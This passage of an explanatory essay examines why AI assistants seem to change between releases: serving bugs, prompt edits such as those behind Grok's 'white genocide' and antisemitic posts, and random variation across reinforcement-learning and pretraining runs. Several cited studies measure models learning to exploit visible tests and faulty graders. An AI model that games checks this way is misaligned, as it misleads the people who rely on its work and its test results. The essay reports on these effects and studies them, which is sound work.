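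The software fault came from a change meant to save money. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so it has a record of why it made each edit. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing text it had already processed. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too soon. Two unrelated experiments made the fault hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm it.

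The prompt edit was a response to a training quirk. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as more verbose than its predecessor, so before the launch the company added an instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of testing showed no harm. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect and used a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction.

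The drop in score is weaker evidence than a bug in the code. Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks. If the score fell 3 percentage points from about 60%, and the model attempted a different set of 500 tasks with each version of the prompt, the standard error of the difference would also be about 3 points. For the drop to equal two standard errors, each version would need roughly 2,100 tasks, or fewer if both were tested on the same ones. Luck is less likely because two models had matching drops, but the drop appeared in only one of several evaluations.

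The API, which lets developers use the models without Claude Code, was unaffected. This is strong evidence that the weights had not changed for the worse. However, none of the three changes was active between April 10 and April 16. People who had not yet installed the corrected version might still have encountered the deletion bug on those days, but complaints from people who had installed it would need another explanation. Anthropic did not publish daily counts of complaints.

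OpenAI's Codex team investigated similar complaints about its coding tool in October 2025 and found no single large fault that explained them (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). The team attributed the complaints to a combination of several smaller problems and gradual shifts in behavior, some of which new features had encouraged.

### Grok in May 2025: an unauthorized instruction

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when a user tags it. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a debunked conspiracy theory, in answers to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes its reply to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. Grok gave the statistics, then discussed attacks on white farmers.

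xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. In the statement, which IT-Online quotes, the company said that the change had bypassed its code review. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to monitor the bot around the clock.

Outsiders could confirm the behavior but not the cause. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that journalists at CNBC and Gizmodo independently verified the replies, many of which X then appears to have deleted. xAI did not disclose the wording of the instruction or who had added it. Grok described an instruction to accept the narrative as real, but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* cautions that a chatbot can invent such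 details.

Better evidence comes from *Grok's 'white genocide' responses show how generative AI can be weaponized*, in which Foulds, Feldman and Pan report that researchers got similar replies by putting a similar instruction in front of ordinary prompts. This shows that such an instruction is enough to produce the behavior. The replies also lasted only a few hours, and new weights would be an unlikely cause of so brief an episode.

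In February 2025, xAI removed prompt instructions that had shielded Elon Musk and Donald Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation. Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer than they had been before xAI added the instructions. The Decoder took this as a sign that xAI might also be using other controls, such as fine-tuning.

### Grok in July 2025: old instructions in new code

On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that many of the posts later disappeared. xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the model received a post. The update added obsolete instructions to the prompt and went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. the next day.

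xAI's full statement, which the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, describes a more thorough test than the one in May. Engineers removed instructions in a series of experiments and identified three that mattered. One told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post and to reply like a human in an engaging way. In a thread full of hate speech, xAI concluded, these led Grok to join in. After deleting the instructions, the company simulated the original threads again and confirmed that the problem had gone.

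This is the right experiment, but xAI published no rates, so outsiders can't judge how much each line contributed. Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that the lines also never appeared in the public collection of prompts that xAI had started after the May episode. xAI said that no other service using a Grok model was affected. Users could check part of this at the time, because the private chat tab stayed open while the X account was frozen, according to KEYT. But a private chat doesn't normally contain other people's extremist posts, so it lacks one of the contributing factors.

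Grok's published prompt is a rival explanation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI added a line to the prompt over the July 4 weekend telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The Daily Dot mentions strange replies from as early as July 5, two days before the faulty update. These few examples do not show that the rate of such replies had already risen, since people were searching for them by then, but they suggest that the update was not the only influence.

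On July 15, xAI restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. If allowing such answers had been enough to cause the posts, they should have returned, but The Decoder doesn't mention that they did. This favors xAI's account, although xAI had also released a new model, Grok 4, by then.

Musk's comments fit less well with xAI's claim that the cause was independent of the underlying model. He first said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported. On July 12 he wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025).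 Both accounts can be true, since the obsolete instructions may have triggered the posts while training determined how far Grok went in following them. Giving the same instructions and threads to several companies' models would show how much depended on Grok's weights.

In a related test described by The Decoder, The New York Times ran Grok through the API with system prompts that xAI had used at different times and asked it 41 political questions. By the July 11 version, its answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, though it still leaned left on subjects such as abortion. A prompt can therefore change a model's apparent politics within days, but training limits the change.

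A smaller problem after the launch of Grok 4 involved web search as well as the model's weights and prompt. When someone asked for its surname, the model had none, so it searched the web, found the MechaHitler meme in posts from an earlier episode and repeated it. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and links to the prompt edit that the company made in response.

### How well each cause was established

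The table runs roughly from the best-supported explanation to the weakest.

| Cause | Developer's evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Token selection, Haiku 3.5 | Short program reproduces the bug; other processors give correct results | No share of requests |
| Deleted reasoning, Claude Code | Error found in the code | No count of affected sessions |
| Corrupted output, Claude | Symptoms limited to one platform; rollback | Few details of the error |
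| Obsolete instructions, Grok in July | Experiments on individual lines; simulation of the original threads | No rates; earlier odd replies |
| Length limit, Claude Code | Lower score with the line in place | One evaluation of unknown size |
| Unauthorized instruction, Grok in May | Reversal of the change | Wording never published |
| Token selection, Sonnet 4 | None; engineers could not reproduce it | May never have happened |

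Most of these explanations rest on the developer's own account, as does OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o. But Anthropic and xAI could undo a suspected change and retest the same weights within hours, while OpenAI would have had to retrain GPT-4o to test the thumbs-up reward in the same way.

A different training run would not have prevented the corrupted Claude output, because the servers would have inserted stray characters into any model's answers. The effects of a faulty prompt depend more on the model's weights. A differently trained Grok might have followed the July instructions less readily, and the random seed used in training could in principle have affected how readily it followed them. But a developer can measure how a prompt affects its existing model without knowing how models from other runs would respond.

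### What a report that a model "changed" can show

User reports often reveal that something is wrong without showing what it is. Anthropic's evaluations missed faults that its users noticed, and the company says specific, reproducible examples helped it find them. But in both 2025 and 2026, the early complaints looked like ordinary variation in user feedback.

One person's experience is usually too small a sample to show that an assistant has changed. Suppose Claude solved 16 of a user's last 20 problems before some date and 12 of 20 after it. The drop of 20 percentage points has a standard error of about 14, and the later problems may simply have been harder. Many independent complaints that begin on the same day are much stronger evidence, although publicity can also lead people to notice faults they would have ignored. Contradictory reports can both be accurate, because a routing error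 can degrade one user's session without affecting another's.

For a user who has saved some prompts and answers, the most useful step is to run the same prompts many times through the API, on a dated version of the model and with the old settings. If the answers match the old ones, the product's prompt, defaults or handling of the conversation probably changed. If they are worse, the user can try the same version on another cloud service, which might use different hardware. A problem that appears on every service suggests new weights or a fault in software that the services share, and only the developer can tell for certain which it is.

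## What repeated reinforcement learning runs show about chance

Serving faults leave a model's weights unchanged, but a new training run produces new weights, and the resulting model can behave differently even if the developer has changed nothing. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small coding model ten times with the same pipeline. In seven runs the model learned to exploit the tests, in two it stopped producing working code, and in one it did neither. Repeated runs like these are the most direct evidence on whether a habit learned in reinforcement learning would return in a new run, though nearly all of them involve small models and few seeds.

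### Where randomness enters a run

At each step of RL, the model draws its answers at random from its probabilities, and the next update depends on which answers it drew. Only a small share of those answers can end up affecting the update, because GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when all the answers to it earn the same reward. *Why2Speak* trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. For about 15 of every 16 prompts, all eight answers earned the same reward. Each step used 16 prompts, so a typical update came from eight answers to a single prompt.

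The order of the prompts matters too. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, searched for schedules of the same coding problems that would delay cheating. The schedules they found let models train 96.6% longer before cheating took over, while going from easy problems to hard ones made the cheating worse. A random shuffle will rarely be as favorable as the best schedule from a search, but it also changes the order of the problems.

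Hardware is another source of variation that the seed doesn't control. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then another 4 gives 1,000, because each result rounds back down. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. A chip may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the tiny difference can change one sampled word, which can change the answer's reward and then the training update. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a small study of RL agents, warns that its software can produce different runs even with a fixed seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, however, reports that one finished model, always choosing its most likely token, wrote exactly the same 5,156 responses twice.

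### How early luck compounds

RL can reward a habit only after the model has shown it. Suppose a habit appears in one answer out of 10,000 and each training step uses 256 answers. After 20 steps the model has written 5,120 answers, and the probability that at least one shows the habit is about 40%. In about four of ten runs, then, the habit would have appeared by that point and could have been reinforced.

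If rewards then double the habit's rate every 20 steps, a run that gets its first reward 40 steps before another will have four times the other's rate until the habit nears its maximum. Luck matters much less for a habit that is already common. If the early steps produce 100 rewarded examples on average, the number typically varies by about 10% between runs, but if the average is one, 37% of runs get none.

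Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this account on models that learned mathematics with another language model as the judge. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each such pattern the researchers calculated, before training,

$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,f$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per step, $p$ is the share of answers that show the pattern, and $f$ is the share of those that the judge accepts. Exposure is thus the expected number of rewarded examples per step at the start. In all 12 main runs where the model came to exploit a pattern, the first one it exploited had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone picked out the right pattern in only six. The model had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded examples before exploitation took off. In the main runs, no pattern with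 an exposure below 1.92 took off within 300 steps.

These patterns appeared in only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model, too few to study directly. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted them in fine-tuning examples. The main runs varied both the planted amounts and the seed, so they do not show what changing the seed alone would do.

A smaller experiment from the same study is closer to a rerun. It used three settings, each with two patterns planted in fixed amounts, and ran each setting with two seeds. In every setting, the model exploited the same pattern first under both seeds, so the pipeline determined which habit came first. But the two runs did not always end with the same habit, and chance seems to have determined which one lasted. In one setting, the first pattern was a stock opening that fooled the judge 61% of the time, and its rival fooled the judge 90% of the time. Under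 one seed, the rival had replaced the first pattern by step 300, despite an exposure below 1.5 before training. Under the other, the rival had already dropped out of the model's answers, so training could not reinforce it and the first pattern stayed.

Chance has more influence when the model usually fails. GRPO gives a rewarded answer an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one in a group of eight to earn the reward, but only about 0.35 if seven do. A lucky exploit therefore changes the model most on problems that it can't otherwise solve. In the main runs, every case of exploitation came from training on hard problems.

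When a habit is common from the start, training runs with different random seeds tend to change in the same direction. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes five GRPO runs from a model that already exploited a faulty grader in 56.2% of its answers. After 320 more answers, the average exploitation rate had risen to 97.8% and the share of correct answers had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. Exploitation rose and correct answers fell in all five runs.

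### Ten runs of one coding experiment

The main study in *HACKTRACE* used Qwen3-8B, but the ten-seed experiment used a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. The model wrote one solution to a short Python problem. It could see one test in the prompt but not the others. Passing the visible test earned 1 point, minus 0.003 points for every 100 characters of code. A program that just returned the expected output for that test earned the point and lost little to the length penalty because it was short. Each run had 120 steps of GRPO, with eight answers per problem. The researchers then tested the model on 60 new problems.

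Ten more runs added a penalty for apparent dishonesty. After each solution, the system inserted a question about whether the model had answered truthfully and the fixed reply "Yes". A classifier estimated the probability of cheating from the model's internal activations at that point, and the system subtracted ten times that probability from the reward.

| Result after 120 steps | Without penalty | With penalty |
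|---|---|---|
| Exploited the tests | 7 runs | 2 runs |
| Collapsed | 2 runs | 1 run |
| Honest | 1 run | 7 runs |
| Problems fully solved, average | 1.2% | 28.5% |

Jiang and colleagues counted a run as collapsed if it passed the visible test on fewer than 5% of problems. They counted it as exploiting the tests if its pass rate on the visible test was more than 30 percentage points higher than its pass rate on all the tests. They called the remaining runs "alive and honest".

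The results for individual seeds show that two of these labels are less clear than they look. The one "honest" run without the penalty passed the visible test on five problems and fully solved none. So every run without the penalty failed to learn useful programming, and the seed affected only how it failed. With the penalty, one of the two exploiting runs had a gap of 33 points, just over the limit. It fully solved 21 problems, more than two of the runs labeled honest did.

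A two-sided Fisher exact test comparing seven exploiting runs out of ten with two out of ten gives a p-value of about 0.07. If the borderline run had passed the visible test on two fewer problems, the comparison would have been seven against one, with a p-value of 0.02. The increase in honest runs from one to seven also gives a p-value of 0.02. The penalty probably helped, but ten runs per condition are barely enough to show it, even for a difference this large. Seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate from 35% to 93%, and two out of ten with a rate from 3% to 56%.

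### What the odds mean for two successive releases

In this experiment the pipeline set the odds of each outcome, and the seed determined which outcome a particular run produced. The same reasoning applies to a developer that trains each release once. If an unchanged pipeline produces a habit in a share $p$ of runs, the probability that two independent releases differ is

$$2p(1-p)$$

At the 20% rate of the penalized runs, the two releases would differ in 32% of pairs. In half of those, or 16% of all pairs, the habit would appear in the second release but not the first. Users would then reasonably ask what the developer had changed, even though it had changed nothing.

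If a change in the pipeline had instead raised the rate from 20% to 70%, the habit would be new in the second release in 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of pairs. That makes a new habit 3.5 times as likely with this change as without any change. This is some evidence of a cause in the pipeline, but a fairly low prior probability of such a change would outweigh it. The comparison can even suggest an increase when a developer has lowered the rate, since a drop from 70% to 20% leaves a 6% chance that only the new release has the habit.

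The calculation assumes independent runs, so it doesn't apply directly to releases that share earlier training.

### Runs that differ mainly in timing

Two runs that look different at a given step may be heading for the same result at different speeds. Deng and colleagues collected 325 RL runs of small Qwen models on programming problems with exploitable graders, and recorded when the model in each run first cheated in at least half of its answers. For each of eight pipelines, they repeatedly split ten seeds into two sets of five. The median times of the two sets differed by 24% on average.

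If the times are roughly normally distributed, an error of that size implies that the standard deviation between single runs is about 40% of the typical time. Suppose cheating takes over after 200 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 80 steps. A developer that stops training at step 150 would find cheating dominant in about 27% of runs, compared with 50% at step 200 and about 89% at step 300. Whether a habit looks like a matter of chance therefore depends partly on when training ends.

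Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that tracks the probability of correct, cheating and other answers for each prompt, draws answers at random, and updates the probabilities. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. For the eight pipelines, which used a 4-billion-parameter model, its median error was 11.3%, less than half the error from five real runs, and it ranked the pipelines more accurately. The simulator has no rounding errors or random starting weights, so random answers and prompt schedules may account for much of the variation.

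Deng and colleagues found that a higher rate of cheating before training did not always make cheating take over sooner. This seems to conflict with the results on exposure, but Lyu and colleagues compared patterns competing within one run, while Deng and colleagues compared whole pipelines that also differed in features such as prompt order, learning rate and number of answers.

The longer runs in *HACKTRACE* also differed in timing. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a strong penalty for cheating, and in some runs the model stopped producing any code, perhaps because the penalty also fell on honest solutions. At step 120, the share of empty answers ranged from 7% to 100% across ten seeds. By step 360, it was at least 88% in nine seeds and 20% in the tenth. With 60 attempts per run, sampling error is at most about 6 percentage points, which is too small to explain the early differences,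 though most of them were temporary.

Results varied more across seeds with a different penalty, which came from the study's proposed monitor. This monitor reads the model's activations while the model writes code. One of ten seeds fell from 100% empty answers at step 120 to 17% at step 240. Another started at 87%, rose to 98% and stayed there. At step 360 the seeds still ranged from 0% to 98%, so more training did not make their results converge.

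The weight of a penalty also affects how much the seed matters. In one version of the experiment, some visible tests had a wrong expected value, so an honest program could not pass them. When the truthfulness penalty had a weight of 10, cheating solutions made up an average of 5% of those that passed the visible tests late in training, across five seeds. At a weight of 1, the average was 51% across six seeds, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% to 84%. An interval that wide implies a standard deviation between seeds of about 40 percentage points, close to the largest possible value of 50, so cheating must have been either very common or very rare in most of the six runs.

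### Significant results that another seed reversed

*Why2Speak* shows how a researcher with only one run could draw a confident conclusion that another run would contradict. The paper uses a "dependence gap" to measure how much a model's decision depends on the content of its reasoning. The researchers either cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced all of it with neutral filler of the same length. The gap is how often the decision changed with filler minus how often it changed with half the reasoning. Before RL, these rates were 40.3% and 27.7%, a gap of +0.126.

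The researchers then trained the model for 150 steps with a reward for correct decisions, using three seeds. The gaps were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each differed significantly from zero in a test across conversations, with p-values of 0.02, 0.0015 and less than 0.000001. Someone could have reported from the second run alone that this reward makes decisions depend less on the content of reasoning than on filler, or the opposite from the third run alone.

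More conversations would make each gap more precise, but the three runs would still be only three observations of what the reward does.

A second reward added a bonus for decisions that depended on the reasoning, and the average gap over three seeds was about 0.06 higher with it. But the six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and half of those divisions give a difference at least that large, so the data provide almost no evidence that the bonus affected the gap.

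### Three seeds of fine-tuning in Greek

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* compares several habits across random seeds, but the repeated stage was supervised fine-tuning, not RL. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek in three runs that differed only in the starting values of the added weights and the order of the examples.

| Seed | Accuracy | Reasoning in Greek | No answer in the required form |
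|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 100% | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 100% | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 100% | 3% |

The model reasoned in the same language in all three runs, and the typical length of its reasoning varied only from 132 to 152 words. How often it ended with the requested answer line varied greatly between runs. Nearly all of the reasoning examples were in Greek, so every run trained the model strongly to reason in Greek. The rate of Greek reasoning reached its maximum with every seed, so it had no room to vary and may look steadier than it would at a middling rate.

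Three runs also give little information about how much results usually vary. The researchers estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points for accuracy, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. They calculated that reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference between two pipelines would take about 11 seeds per pipeline.

The study included RL, with one seed per reward. It started from a related model that failed to give the required answer line 24.1% of the time. Three combinations of rewards, each including one for this line, lowered the failure rate to between 2.5% and 5.6%. The three runs are not repeats, but their failure rates are similar. An explicit reward can apparently make a habit more consistent where fine-tuning left it partly to chance.

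A fourth run used random rewards, providing a rare measurement of chance drift. The rate of missing answer lines fell from 24.1% to 22.1%. The share of answers that leaked into the reasoning rose from 3.53% to 3.61%, and the share of Greek reasoning rose from 97.98% to 98.06%. Random updates had little effect over 16,000 sampled answers at a low learning rate. If other training is similar, drift alone is unlikely to explain a large change in a common habit. But this was a single run, and random rewards may average out faster than a real reward that happens to favor one style in a few early groups.

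### Which habits look stable

Habits seem to recur most reliably across runs when they are common at the start or when training consistently favors them. All five runs with the faulty grader ended in the same exploit, as did Zhao and colleagues' three runs with the grader loophole. Greek reasoning appeared under every seed. Results vary more when a habit is rare at first, when the rewards for and against it are nearly balanced, or when a competing habit earns the same reward. Timing varies even for habits that most runs eventually develop.

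By this pattern, a general tendency to flatter should recur across runs more reliably than a particular favorite word. Most models already flatter somewhat before RL, whereas "goblin" was one of many rare words that could have made an answer playful. This is only an inference, because repeated RL runs that measure flattery, wording or answer length are hard to find. Most of the studies with several seeds measure accuracy or cheating, which a program or another model can easily count.

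Agreement among a few seeds can also be misleading. If all three of three runs show a habit, as many as 63% of further runs could lack it before the original result would be surprising at the usual 5% level. The figure is 45% for five out of five and 26% for ten out of ten. To claim that a habit appears in nearly every run, researchers therefore need many more seeds or a good reason to expect it from the rewards.

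It is unclear how far these results apply to commercial models. The main *HACKTRACE* runs used eight answers to one problem per step, or 960 answers in 120 steps. A habit that occurs in one of every 10,000 answers would have only a 9% chance of appearing even once in such a run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote more than five million answers during RL, so the same habit would appear about 530 times on average. Chance should therefore matter less in large runs for habits of that frequency. But much rarer habits can also appear in large runs and have more steps in which to grow, so chance may still determine which of those a release picks up.

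## Chance fixed before reinforcement learning: the pretraining run and the reward model

Nearly all the repeated RL runs described so far started from a single trained model. Chance in the training of that model, or of any reward model that scores the answers, can also affect how a release behaves. If the developer repeats only the RL stage, every repeat carries over the same chance effects, and the resulting habit looks like something the whole pipeline reliably produces.

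The first section used $d_j$ for the amount by which one run departs from its pipeline's average. That amount has two parts:

$$d_j = u_j + v_j$$

where $u_j$ comes from the pretraining run and $v_j$ from all later stages. If the two parts are independent, complete reruns vary by $\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_v^2$, but reruns of the later stages show only $\sigma_v^2$.

### 150 models from 75 pretraining runs

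Chang and colleagues measured both parts in their October 2026 experiment. They began with 75 base models from DataDecide, a public collection that has three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes, each a text corpus with a particular choice of sources and filtering. Each base model had 1 billion parameters and had trained on 100 billion tokens. The researchers gave every base model the same safety training twice, with a different seed each time, which produced 150 models. Each model answered the same 3,212 prompts 20 times, and a classifier recorded which answers were refusals.

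This gives each model 3,212 failure rates, one for each prompt, where a failure is an answer that does not refuse. The researchers compared models by the correlation between their failure rates, which is 1 if the rates rise and fall together perfectly across prompts and 0 if they are unrelated. With only 20 answers per prompt, sampling noise would keep the correlation below 1 even for two identical models. To correct for this, the researchers divided each correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}$, where $\rho$ is the expected correlation between two separate measurements of the same model.

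| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new post-training seed hardly changed which prompts a model refused, but a new pretraining run on the same data changed this noticeably. Changing the data as well made little further difference. In all 25 recipes, the average change was smallest with a new seed, larger with a new pretraining run, and largest when the data changed too. Models from the same pretraining run also agreed much more closely than models from different runs in tests with other safety data and with smaller models.

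The pattern of refusals was distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. For each of the 75 runs, the researchers took the model from one post-training seed and looked for the model from the other seed with the most similar refusals. The match came from the same pretraining run every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. A similar search for the data recipe succeeded in only 24 of 50 attempts.

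The classifier is the weakest part of the experiment because it missed many refusals. It estimated the average failure rate at 52.8%, while a check against human labels put it at 27.8%. Two of the researchers also labeled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, and the correlation was again higher within a pretraining run than between runs, by 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294).

### How often a model fails and on which prompts

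The failure rate averaged over all prompts depended much more on the data. The recipe accounted for 49% of its variance across the 150 models, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%.

The correlations imply shares of the same kind for the pattern of refusals. If each model's list, after subtracting its average, is the sum of four independent parts (one common to all the models, one from the recipe, one from the pretraining run and one from the post-training seed), then the correlation between two models is the share of the variance that comes from the parts they have in common. The common part accounts for 0.779 of the variance, the recipe for 0.032, the pretraining run for 0.173 and the post-training seed for 0.016. The table leaves out the common part and gives the other three as percentages of their total.

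| Source of variation | Which prompts fail | Overall failure rate | 95% interval for the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 14% | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 78% | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 7% | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The intervals are wide and overlap, so the order of the three sources is uncertain for the overall rate.

The two measures can disagree because a correlation doesn't depend on averages. Suppose one model fails 60% of the time on one prompt and 20% on another, and a second model has the same rates in reverse. Their overall rates are equal, but their patterns are opposite. If the second model instead fails 70% and 30% of the time, the patterns match and the overall rates differ by 10 points. Changing the data recipe seems mostly to raise or lower failures on many prompts together, as in the second example.

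A pretraining run mostly changes which prompts a model fails on, and these changes largely cancel in the average. If its effects on different prompts were independent and typically 15 points in size, the average over 3,212 prompts would move by less than 0.3 points. But a single model's overall rate typically lay 3.44 points from the average for its recipe. By the shares in the table, the pretraining run alone would produce a departure of about 2.7 points, and the post-training seed alone about 2.1. The pretraining run must therefore also make a model somewhat more or less inclined to refuse in general.

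A developer that repeated only the post-training would have seen a typical spread of 2.1 points in the overall rate instead of 3.44. For the pattern of refusals, it would have seen only about a twelfth of the disagreement between complete reruns. The spread also makes data recipes hard to compare. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons reversed the ranking based on all the models.

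Something similar may be true of other habits. For example, another pretraining run on the same data might produce an assistant that flatters users about as often but on different subjects. Nobody has tested this for flattery.

### Repeating a pretraining run with its own seed

Chang and colleagues also trained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, with identical starting weights and data order. Models built on these reruns had an average correlation of 0.844 with those built on the original, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds. If the seed determined the result, the correlation should have been about 0.985, the value for copies of one run on this recipe. Sharing a seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between 0.814 and 0.985.

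The runs diverged almost immediately. In a shorter test of three runs with the same seed, nearly all the blocks of weights differed after the first step, by about 2.5 parts in a million. After 100 steps, the difference was about 2%. At the end of one full rerun, the weights were 94% as far from the original run's weights as those of a run with a different seed. The researchers suspect that the rounding differences began in part of the attention calculation, but they did not isolate the source.

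They also trained runs that shared only their starting weights or only their data order. Sharing either one alone did not detectably increase the correlation, so the saved weights are the only reliable record of a chance effect from pretraining.

### Later stages with and without reinforcement learning

Post-training in this experiment consisted of supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both stages use fixed text, and the post-training seed changed only the order of the examples. The researchers stopped before the two RL stages of the pipeline they were following.

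RL also depends on which answers the model happens to sample, so the correlation of 0.984 is weak evidence of how closely two RL runs from the same base model would agree.

Results may also vary unusually little between random seeds when training ends with DPO. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) ran five post-training sequences with three seeds each on three base models, and measured how far the models' answers agreed with Democratic positions. DPO generally reduced the differences between seeds. Whether results also varied less after a later GRPO stage depended on the base model and the measure.

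In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) examined how chance in fine-tuning affects 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in which irrelevant wording changes a choice. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds per combination. Some biases were near zero under one seed and much stronger under another. On average, though, the biases varied only slightly more between seeds than scores on a knowledge test did.

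The overall pattern of biases followed the base model more than the instruction data. On a measure of how distinct groups are, with a maximum of 1, the models scored 0.104 when grouped by base model and 0.028 when grouped by instruction data. Both scores are low, so the patterns overlapped heavily. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, size and data, so the comparison cannot show how much of the base model's influence was chance. Repeated pretraining on the same data, as in the 150-model experiment, can separate chance from these differences.

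Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instruction data, with five seeds per setting, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this share in every setting, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

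The seed's effect was probably smaller than nine points. Each score is based on 440 answers and has a standard error of up to 2 points, so sampling alone could typically spread the scores of five identical models over four or five points. The researchers also singled out the widest of many ranges. Still, the fine-tuning pipeline made the model more harmful with every seed tested, so chance affected the size of the change but not its direction.

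Fine-tuning sometimes matters more than pretraining. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT, an older language model that researchers adapted to tasks such as classifying text. In that work, a new fine-tuning seed changed the models' predictions more than a new pretraining seed did.

### The last data before post-training

An inherited difference can also stay hidden until a later stage brings it out. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 49 billion tokens and continued its pretraining in six separate branches. Each branch was trained on 500 million more tokens, about 1% of the earlier total, from a single kind of source. For example, one used general web pages, another mathematics, and another safety text, which included harmful scenarios and critiques of unsafe answers. All six then received the same supervised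 fine-tuning, after which they were within about a point of each other in refusals, instruction following and general ability.

Identical further training made the branches diverge. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rates of the web and safety branches fell, averaged over three tests with harmful requests.

| Training after fine-tuning | Web branch | Safety branch |
|---|---|---|
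| DPO | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| GRPO | 16.9 | 6.1 |

The GRPO training rewarded correct answers to problems that asked for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both branches learned this equally well, reaching about 59% accuracy. The reward did not involve refusals, so the loss of refusals was a side effect, and its size depended on each branch's earlier training data. A developer who tested the two models before RL would have had no reason to expect different results.

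The position of the safety text mattered too. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same filtered web text and safety text, in opposite orders. After DPO, refusals fell by an average of 20.9 points when the safety text came last and 35.9 points when it came first.

In most pipelines this would depend more on the developer's choices than on chance. If a developer shuffles its corpus, the last 1% is close to a random sample of the whole. For example, if the last 500 million tokens are split into documents of 1,000 tokens each, a topic that makes up 1% of the corpus would fill about 5,000 of those documents, give or take 70. A different seed could hardly change the mix of topics at the end of pretraining, but finishing with a different dataset could change it completely. If the developer switches datasets and the next release shows a new habit after RL, the developer might look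 for the cause in the rewards and overlook the pretraining data.

The study used three seeds for the fine-tuning and later training, but did not vary the seed for the final stretch of pretraining. Part of the gap between any two branches could therefore come from chance in that stretch. Chance is unlikely to explain all of it, because the safety text also helped in a second model family, where the web branch lost 25.3 points and the safety branch lost 10.5.

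The effect faded as the 500 million tokens became a smaller share of training. The safety branch's advantage after DPO was 9.1 points when those tokens equaled 1% of earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1% and about 0.5 points at 0.0125%. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests.

### Chance in the reward model

A reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model, so chance in both that model's pretraining and its own fine-tuning can affect it. The most direct experiment on this is old and used small models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained T5 five times with different seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy into five separate reward models per task, giving 25 per task at each size.

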